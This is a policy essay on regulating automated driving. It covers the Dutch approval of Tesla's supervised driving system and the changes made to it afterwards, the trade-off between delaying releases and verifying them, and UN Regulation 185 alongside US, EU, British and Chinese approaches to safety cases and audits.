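In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given the RDW and Swedish regulators its own published safety statistics. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted criticised the statistics, according to *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. The RDW denied that Tesla's data were misleading and pointed to its own tests, according to *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (NL Times, 2026).

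The RDW may well be right, but outsiders can't tell. It treats manufacturers' submissions as commercially sensitive, and Tesla wanted a promise that its data would never become public, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026). Even when a regulator makes a good decision from secret evidence, it can't easily use that evidence to persuade anyone else that the decision was good.

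The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, had objected within a week of the approval. Its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) raised concerns about hands-off use and manoeuvres the car begins by itself. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* collected drivers' clips of mistakes on Dutch roads, such as changing lanes across a solid white line, though the clips don't show how often such mistakes happen. It also pointed out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate crashes involving such systems.

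By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) using the system without "any relevant incidents", according to the RDW. Drivers with the American death rate would have an 85% chance of covering that distance without a death. The public also needs to know which incidents the RDW counts as relevant. According to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026), the RDW receives monthly reports instead of the usual yearly ones, and said in late November that it had still not had to intervene over an incident.

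### What changed in the product

The version approved in April let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Where the limit is 80 km/h, the setting allows 120 km/h, which more than doubles the braking distance. Tesla argued that drivers needed a margin because the car sometimes misreads the limit. Traficom acknowledged this, but noted that the setting also made deliberate speeding possible.

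Several governments objected, and Germany made its support for EU-wide approval conditional on a 10% cap on the speed margin and a new name. The RDW approved both changes on 3 November at Tesla's request (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). The product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The speed setting also returns to zero whenever the car starts (IT之家, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026). Drivers must now hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and they get earlier warnings when their attention drifts (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

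Reviewers in other countries deserve much of the credit for these changes, since the Dutch had already approved the 50% setting. No crash was needed to prompt the changes, but they mostly limit what drivers can ask the car to do and don't correct mistakes in the neural network.

Finland's review raised a concern that is harder to resolve by changing a setting. Traficom called the driver's monitoring and intervention "the system's primary means of risk management", but a driver whose hands are off the wheel has to take hold of it before steering, and it may be turning at the time. Relying on the driver to intervene is close to the assumption Boeing made about how pilots would react to MCAS. Regulators could test it in the same way, with ordinary drivers who don't know what is about to go wrong. Vimal (2026) reported in *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* that Finland recognised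 the Dutch approval in November.

Twelve EU countries had done so by early December. A committee of member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Tesla needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi writes that the national approvals end after six months if the proposal fails, though the RDW had earlier said that the Dutch approval would remain valid.

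### What assurance costs in time

The money that certification costs is only part of the price, because a delayed improvement can also cost lives. The cases so far give very different delays:

| What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Tesla began replacing FSD Beta 10.3 | About two days after release |
| Airlines restored the earlier A320 software | 29 days from the incident to the order, then about three days for nearly all aircraft |
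| Waymo finished correcting its first school bus fault | Eight weeks after the first known event |
| The RDW and Tesla tested the supervised system | More than 18 months |

The RDW hasn't asked for another 18 months for every update, which would limit Tesla to two updates in three years. It approved the November changes within weeks of Tesla announcing the new name. It concluded that the changes would not make the car drive worse, did not amend the original approval, and notified the nine other countries then using it.

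An engineer can check a speed cap in an afternoon. A retrained end-to-end network is harder to check because its behaviour may have changed anywhere. Ten cars, each driving eight hours a day, would take 38 days to repeat all 3,000 hours of testing. That delay is tolerable twice a year but not every two weeks, and a summer test wouldn't cover snow.

A regulator can avoid part of this conflict by treating withdrawals differently from new versions. Going back to an approved version needs little new evidence, as with the A320. Tesla could have withdrawn 10.3 just as quickly under a strict approval system, while the corrected version waited for tests.

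Companies also lose time keeping records. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (Steghöfer, Knauss and colleagues, 2019) reports on a focus group with three industry experts about frequent releases, mainly in the car industry. The difficulties included keeping trace links up to date as the software changes and certifying the software in increments. Three experts' accounts are enough to identify these problems but not to show how many weeks they take.

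#### Whether automation shortens the work

Automated tests, trace tools and AI coding tools speed up different parts of preparing a release. Suppose a release needs ten weeks of assurance: four to run tests, two to update records, and four for people to investigate failures and decide whether the car is safe. Making the first two parts ten times faster cuts the total to 4.6 weeks, and making them a hundred times faster cuts it only to just over four. To shorten it further, the company needs more reviewers or fewer failures to investigate.

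An AI tool that only writes code faster doesn't shorten any of this, and may lengthen the queue of changes to check. AI could help more by proposing missing trace links or sorting thousands of failed simulations, if people measure how often it is wrong. A tool that finds 95% of broken links saves a lot of searching, but someone still has to look for the other 5%.

Using one AI system to write both the code and the tests is also risky. If it misreads a rule about school buses, its tests will contain the same error as its code and won't catch it. Aviation's rule that someone other than the author checks the work would still make sense here. The checker could be another AI system, but two systems trained on similar data may well misread the rule in the same way.

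### "The Enemy of Good"

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known argument against delay in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report. Kalra had also worked on RAND's mileage calculation. The report compared American road deaths under different rules for introducing self-driving cars. One rule allowed the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves varied how quickly the cars improved and how widely people used them.

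In the short term, the 10% rule saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios. In the long term, waiting led at best to about the same number of deaths, and in some scenarios to more than half a million additional deaths.

A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose self-driving cars take over a tenth of American driving, where 4,000 people a year would otherwise die. The cars start 10% safer than human drivers and improve steadily until they are 90% safer after 20 years. On average they are 50% safer, so over that time they save 40,000 lives (0.5 × 4,000 × 20) that would be lost if the country waited for the 90% version.

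#### Are early cars already safer?

This assumption matters most. Suppose a company believes its cars are 10% safer when they are actually 20% more dangerous, and they still become 90% safer after 20 years. Over roughly the first three and a half years, they would cause about 1,450 extra deaths. Delaying release until then would avoid these deaths and, if the cars improved just as fast in testing, lose none of the later benefit.

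RAND's argument against waiting applies once a car is safer than people, so developers still need to find out whether it is. Establishing this for deaths is slow, as RAND's mileage calculation showed, but Waymo's injury record is already strong evidence that its cars are safer than people in the places where they drive. Tesla's supervised miles can't provide the same evidence for its robotaxis, because the drivers were correcting the software's mistakes.

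Supervised systems should also be compared with a driver whose car has the crash-avoidance equipment that EU law already requires, rather than with the average driver. In a model letter to ministers, ETSC argued that independent research had found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that equipment. If that is right, delaying such a product inconveniences drivers but causes few deaths.

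#### Do they improve because companies release them?

Kalra and Groves expected the cars to improve with experience on the road. Wider use does reveal rare situations that testers miss, as Waymo's construction-zone fault suggests, but new releases can also make the cars worse. Tesla's version 10.3 did so for a day, and Waymo's August 2025 release made its cars worse around school buses for weeks.

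A company can also learn a good deal without removing the driver, as Tesla does from its supervised fleet. The less that learning depends on driverless release, the less harm a delay does. But even in the simple calculation, where the cars improve at the same rate whether or not anyone releases them, waiting for near-perfection loses 40,000 lives.

#### Can a bad release set everyone back?

Suppose that two years after an early launch, a terrible crash leads to a ban. The cars return only in year 25, five years after a country that waited would have introduced the 90% version. The early launch saves about 1,100 lives before the ban but loses 18,000 during the extra five years, a net loss of nearly 17,000 compared with waiting. Early release would still be the better bet unless the chance of such a ban were above roughly 70%.

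A ban that long seems unlikely. Uber resumed road tests nine months after the Tempe crash, and other companies continued theirs. A crash caused by software that a regulator had never examined might bring a harsher response now that robotaxis carry the public. The 70% figure also assumes that the early cars are safer and keep improving. If the early savings were a tenth as large, a 19% chance of the same ban would be enough to make waiting the better choice.

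## UN Regulation 185 and the national laws on audits

The Dutch approval of Tesla's software applies to cars whose drivers must watch the road. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles whose software does all the driving. Companies must have an audited safety management system, write a safety case, and keep monitoring their vehicles after launch. The rules resemble UL 4600 more than DO-178C, and they don't bind the United States.

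The forum where governments negotiate vehicle standards adopted two texts because countries belong to two treaties. The texts have largely the same technical content but differ in legal force, as the law firm Covington explains in *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026). UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the members that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that the United States, China and Canada have joined, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

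Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier effective date, about a month after the June vote. A member can accept the regulation but delay applying it.

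### What the authority examines

The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. It also covers systems that drive only on motorways and then hand control back to a person who may have been reading.

A Waymo software release made cars drive past stopped school buses, and this fault is a useful test of what each requirement could catch.

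The safety management system covers the driving system from development through the years after launch. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft technical regulation, describes regular internal and external audits. An auditor could have asked how Waymo decides which situations to test again after changing how its software predicts what other road users will do. The answer might have exposed a gap in that process, but it wouldn't have shown whether the cars stopped for buses.

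In its safety case, the company must argue, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is higher than the average driver and close to the attentive driver that Waymo uses as a yardstick, but it has no numerical threshold. The performance requirements are also general. One is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Sidley found no quantitative limits in the draft.

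#### Simulation and coverage

Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Because companies can run far more tests in simulation than on a track, the rules require them to show that their simulators are credible. Suppose a simulator assumes that a car on a wet road can brake at 8 metres per second squared, when the real figure is 6. From 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), the simulated car stops in 14 metres, but the real one needs almost 19. A car that stops three metres short of a pedestrian in the simulator would hit them on the road. A few braking runs on a wet track would reveal the error.

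The company must also show that its tests cover the conditions in which the car will drive. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs of the regulation. The safety case has to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The ODD (operational design domain) is the set of conditions the system is designed for. The tests have to include normal driving, situations where the car must act quickly to avoid a crash, and failures such as a broken sensor.

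The company proposes the measure of coverage, and a weak measure can hide gaps in testing. Suppose the company describes each situation by ten features, such as weather, road type and what the vehicle ahead is doing, with five possible values for each. That makes nearly ten million combinations. A common shortcut is to test every pair of values from different features at least once, which takes only about 40 well-chosen tests for the 1,125 pairs. The company could then report 100% coverage. But the tests could easily miss a fault that needs three things at once, such as a stopped school bus, a long wait and a change in the traffic alongside, because 40 tests can include at most 4,800 of the 15,000 possible triples. An assessor has to know to ask which kind of coverage the company means.

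The paragraphs Foretellix quotes from the regulation treat real-world testing as one of three sources of evidence. The company, which sells software for measuring coverage, therefore goes too far when it also claims that miles driven don't count as evidence. But it is right that a mileage total alone shows little about which situations a car has encountered.

#### Confirmatory tests and monitoring

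The authority can run its own tests to confirm the company's results, choosing scenarios using the system's description and the claims in the safety case. These tests may be simulated, according to a European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. If they use the company's simulator, any mistake in it will affect both sets of results, so at least some of the tests should use a real car.

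A small random sample can catch a company that badly overstates its results, but it will probably miss a rare problem. If a company reports that its car passes every scenario when it actually fails 5% of them, an assessor who reruns 20 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one failure. If the car fails only 1%, the chance drops to 18%. Assessors should therefore choose many of the scenarios based on where they suspect a weakness, rather than at random.

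After launch, the company must monitor its vehicles and report serious events to the authorities. The vehicles must also record safety data. Such data would have resolved some of the questions left open in the Toyota trial.

### Who audits, and who pays

Under Regulation 185, the government authority that grants approval reviews the safety case. Under the technical regulation, another designated assessor may review it, depending on the country. European authorities often have private technical firms, including the TÜV companies, carry out tests and inspections, but the government grants the approval. Government approval is a stronger check than the audits Waymo commissioned, because the authority can refuse to let the car on the road.

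The payment arrangements are less of a safeguard. In European type approval, manufacturers generally pay fees that cover the work, and they can choose which country's authority to apply to. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this choice is more worrying than the fees, because a manufacturer can look for a lenient authority. Approval authorities are public bodies and don't depend on a single client as a small audit firm might, but they do compete for work.

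Mutual recognition makes each country's approval more consequential, because the approved system can then be used on the other countries' roads. When the drafting group met in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence also applied to authorities that merely receive another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting it, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A small country therefore doesn't need to hire a team of specialists, but fewer people may be able to spot a mistake. A second country's scrutiny can matter, as when Germany's objections to Tesla's speed setting helped to change a product that the Dutch had already approved.

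A new group will discuss how to apply the rules in practice. Canada, France and Japan chair it, and its secretaries come from the TÜV Association and OICA, the international carmakers' body, according to GlobalAutoRegs. So the inspection industry and the carmakers it will inspect both help to run the group. Governments should be careful about letting the secretaries draft the group's answers about what the rules mean, although secretaries don't decide those answers and the group needs people who know the work.

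#### Costs and benefits

The technical regulation has a section on costs and benefits. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a proposal, dated 19 December 2025, to amend that section. The drafting group approved the text only a month later. In January, NHTSA asked the public for economic data that supported or challenged the requirements.

No company has yet received approval under Regulation 185, so nobody can measure what approval costs or whether approved cars crash less. The closest comparison for how long approval might take is the Dutch review of Tesla's supervised system, which took more than 18 months. An authority's first review of a driverless car could take longer, although later applicants should benefit from what the authority has learned.

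### Coding rules, traceability and updates

The regulation doesn't seem to require MISRA C or any other coding standard. Sidley notes that the technical regulation doesn't mandate any specific technology. Both texts let companies choose how to support their claims, so a company could cite MISRA C as evidence about its conventional code.

During the drafting, in November 2025, Canada submitted a paper whose title suggests it was about verifying the traceability of safety claims. Such traceability links each claim to its evidence, but not necessarily to individual lines of code. In Uber's case, those links could still have revealed that no requirement covered people crossing mid-block.

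The new rules appear to refer to a quality standard incorrectly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British list of drafting problems from October 2026 includes a reference to "ISO 9001 Automotive". No standard has that name, and the drafters may have meant IATF 16949, the car industry's version of ISO 9001.

Software updates are harder to handle. An older UN rule, Regulation 156, requires manufacturers to have a process for deciding whether an update affects anything an authority has approved, and to go back to the authority if it does. This works well when engineers can tell what an update changes, but Boeing misjudged the effects of MCAS, and Waymo misjudged those of its August 2025 release.

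The Netherlands wants to apply a similar method to AI. In October, it proposed that authorities check a company's system for managing AI, including its data, training, testing and control of changes. The proposal draws on standards including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It would avoid both AI tests for individual products and a new approval for each model update, which would remove most of the delay that makes aviation-style approval unattractive for software that changes every few weeks. But nobody outside the company would test a retrained network before release. As a compromise, the company could release updates under its approved process, while the authority keeps a set of scenarios that every release must pass and reruns some of them itself.

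### Changes proposed in October 2026

Governments met in Sydney from 6 to 9 October to plan the next version of Regulation 185, more than three months before the first was due to take effect. The European Commission proposed a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. This makes sense for robotaxis that share software, and the plan might include returning to an earlier software version, as Airbus did.

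The Commission also wants audits to be more consistent between countries, and countries to recognise one another's certificates for safety management systems. If countries recognised certificates before their audits were equally strict, companies would benefit from applying where the audit is easiest.

Another of its proposals is to sort reportable events by objective criteria, including how much a vehicle's speed changes in a collision. Measurements like this are easy to check, but they can't replace reports of dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash.

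For such cases, the Commission suggests "leading" indicators, which measure risky behaviour before anyone is hurt. It tested some on an American dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Even with that good score, most warnings would be false because crashes are so rare. Suppose an indicator flags 90% of crashes and 20% of ordinary stretches of driving, and one stretch in 10,000 ends in a crash. It would raise about 2,200 false alarms for each crash it caught. It could not usefully predict individual crashes, but a sudden rise in the share of flagged stretches after an update would be worth investigating.

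Britain found more basic problems. Some of the regulation's requirements have no instructions for assessing them, so an authority could be unsure how to check that a company has met them. Some assessment instructions don't correspond to any requirement, so an authority could ask for something the company never had to provide. Britain also wants governments to define the kinds of remote support and consider new requirements, including for the kind of remote assistance that went wrong for Waymo in Austin.

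Another British paper discusses approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier could have its software audited once and sell it to several carmakers. The paper lists possible drawbacks, including suppliers who withhold information and confusion over who is legally responsible. Another drawback is that someone who examines one company's equipment by itself could miss a conflict with another company's, such as the radar conflict in Uber's test car. This is a good reason to still test the system in each vehicle, as the paper suggests.

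Japan raised the problem of end-to-end models, which can be cheaper to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. It worries that outsiders can't see how such a model reaches a decision or find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed only that governments first identify the issues, then discuss whether these models need special requirements, and then write amendments.

Governments expect at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Even the guidance on interpreting the first version may not be adopted until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so the first companies could apply while authorities are still working from a draft.

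### Why American law resists process rules

American officials helped write the technical regulation and praised the result. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries in the 1998 treaty should start a national process to adopt a regulation like this one, wholly or in part, and give written reasons if they can't. But Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

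The main obstacle is the legal requirement that vehicle standards be objective. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court found that NHTSA's specification for a crash-test dummy was too loose. The court held that a test must give the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and that compliance must depend on measurements rather than opinion.

A safety case can't meet that standard, because two competent assessors may disagree about whether it is convincing. NHTSA could write an objective process rule, such as "the company must have a document that links every hazard to a test". Anybody could check whether the document exists, but the useful check, whether the links are any good, takes judgement.

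The requirement is sensible because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need to know before a sale whether they have complied. If the test were an official's opinion, a company could sell 100,000 cars in good faith and learn afterwards that the official found its argument weak. Type approval avoids this problem because the official decides before the cars are sold.

#### Tests of behaviour

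NHTSA plans a rule on "behavioral competencies", with tests of how the cars behave, and wants to finish it before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", according to Claims Journal.

In a school bus test, a tester could park a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, then have the car approach. The car would fail if it passed the bus before the lights went off. No one would have to read a safety case to judge the result, and a company couldn't argue that a failing car had passed.

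Companies might design for the test. If the bus always waits 20 seconds, a car that stops waiting after 30 will pass the test. NHTSA could let the tester pick any wait from 10 to 120 seconds and any distance within a range. The test would still be objective because the company would know the limits. NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking already uses ranges of speeds.

Tests also become outdated. The transport department acknowledged in a Federal Register notice (2026) that many of its standards specify tests and hardware designs suited to the cars of the 1970s or 1980s. A list of driving tests from 2028 could also look dated within a few years, and it would cover only dangers that somebody had thought of. The argument for a safety case is strongest where there is no test, because a safety case requires the company to explain how it looked for dangers that weren't on anyone's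 list.

#### Voluntary programmes and Congress

In January 2025, just before the change of administration, NHTSA proposed a voluntary national programme called AV STEP. Participating companies would have had an independent assessor review their safety processes and would have reported data on their operations to NHTSA. In return, they would have had a route to exemptions from standards that driverless vehicles can't easily meet.

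Because joining would have been voluntary, NHTSA could have used judgement in deciding whom to admit, but companies with poor processes would have had the least reason to apply unless they needed an exemption. The proposal had not produced a binding rule by May 2026, when Inside Global Tech wrote that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force.

NHTSA has since turned to guidance. On 31 July 2026, it asked for comments on topics including safety management systems, safety cases and remote assistance. The comment period runs for a year, and the agency plans to publish draft chapters one at a time. Guidance could give companies and courts a clearer idea of good practice, but companies could ignore it, as many did with NHTSA's voluntary self-assessments.

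Congress could go further, since it wrote the requirement for objective standards and can make exceptions to it. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and is meant to replace the states' varying rules with a federal framework. The effect of any bill that requires a safety case will depend on what NHTSA may do with that case. If the agency can only ask for a copy, the document will mostly help investigators after a crash. If it can reject a weak case before launch, the United States will have something close to type approval for driving software.

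### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The annexes to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) include a certificate for the company's safety management system, tests of the vehicle, and a section on the competence of auditors and assessors. Authorities must also judge whether the company's safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios and whether its simulation results are valid. The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon after adoption.

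Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself, and a named company is responsible for how it drives. The safety principles behind that decision must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Act relies on officials rather than private auditors, and aviation's experience supports two of its provisions. Inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does in the United States, and a company can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information. The offence targets the kind of concealment that the House committee alleged at Boeing and that PIP practised on its auditors.

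China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told the UN drafting group that the national rules followed the draft technical regulation but added more detailed provisions. Authorities will therefore have less to interpret than under the UN text, but the rules may need frequent revision.

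| | Legal status | Main check before launch |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Due in force around 30 January 2027 | Authority audits the company, reviews the safety case and can run tests |
| EU rules of 2022 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Authority certifies the safety management system and approves the vehicle |
| Britain | Act passed in 2024 | Government authorises the vehicle |
| China | Mandatory for new types from July 2027 | Vehicle must meet a detailed national standard |
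| United States | Behavioural rule planned, guidance in preparation | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicle |

### The argument over compulsory audits

Several years before the UN vote, the carmakers' group OICA and the European parts suppliers' group CLEPA themselves proposed certifying automated vehicles by evaluating the company's processes and running scenario tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They argued that this would suit both type approval and self-certification. Their best argument is that no fixed list of tests can keep up with the technology, while a company's ability to find and fix problems matters for every version of its software. They also want the same rules everywhere, so that they don't have to prove the same thing to each government separately.

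Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer audits of processes. These audits let a company choose its own methods, and a large manufacturer already has staff who can prepare the documents. A start-up with 50 engineers may find that much harder. It should still have to follow the rules because its cars can do just as much harm, but regulators should base the amount of evidence they require on the danger, not on the length of a standard template.

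Philip Koopman, who worked on UL 4600, has long argued that governments should require companies to follow the industry's own safety standards. Industry engineers helped write them, so a company can't easily call them unreasonable. The objection is that these standards mostly describe how to argue that a system is safe. A company can follow them carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, so somebody outside the company needs the power to disagree.

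Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser (not the David Cummings who reviewed the Toyota trial), has argued that maintaining an AI system is as important as creating it. Roads, vehicles and other drivers' habits change, so a network that was safe at launch can become less safe even if nobody changes it. If that is right, even a good audit before launch is not enough on its own, and the monitoring requirements in Regulation 185 may be more valuable than the approval.

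Safety groups tend to ask for specific tests as well as audits. In the United States, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety has called for a "vision test" to show that a driverless car can detect and respond to what is around it. In October, the European Transport Safety Council joined Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in proposing that a car shouldn't treat someone as ready to take over driving until they have responded appropriately. People outside the car have the strongest claim to such protections because they never agreed to share the road with it.

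Regulators disagree about which kind of evidence to rely on most. Japan's co-chair of the UN drafting group explained that the new rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Morrison wants rules that rely more on the tests. Even a small agency can enforce a pass-or-fail test, which needs a track, some equipment and a written procedure. Checking a safety case takes experts who can argue with the company's engineers, and a complete driving system is far more complicated than the Toyota throttle that NASA ran out of time to check. An authority without enough of its own experts would have to accept much of what the company tells it, as the FAA did with MCAS.
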